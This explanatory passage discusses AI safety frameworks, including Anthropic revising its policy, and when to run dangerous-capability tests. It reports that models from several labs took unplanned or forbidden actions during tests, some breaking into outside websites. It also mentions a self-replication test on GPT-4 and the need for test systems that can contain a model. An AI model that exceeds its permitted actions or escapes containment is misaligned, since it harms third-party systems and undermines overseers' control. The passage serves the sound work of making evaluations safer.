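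Safety frameworks carry some of this risk because many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Anthropic found its fixed lists of future protections too rigid and has since replaced them with a requirement for a convincing argument that a model is safe, but a competitor that copied the lists may still be using them. Williams and Freund warn the industry against settling on one approach too early, and welcome Anthropic's willingness to revise its own. The company had revised its policy seven times by the end of May 2026. Being free to revise the policy also allowed it to withdraw the pledge, so making a framework harder to change would protect its mistakes as well as its good parts.

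Running a test too early can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models took unplanned or forbidden actions during tests. Some of the models broke into outside websites, sometimes because the developer had set up the test wrongly. A test of hacking ability needs a model that can hack and a computer system that can contain it. If that system won't be ready for another six months, running the test now may do more damage than waiting.

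The danger is much smaller with weak models. ARC Evals' test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself carried little risk because the model turned out to be bad at it. An evaluator who starts with weak models can learn to build secure test systems before models can escape them, which is one way an early start can reduce the danger it creates.
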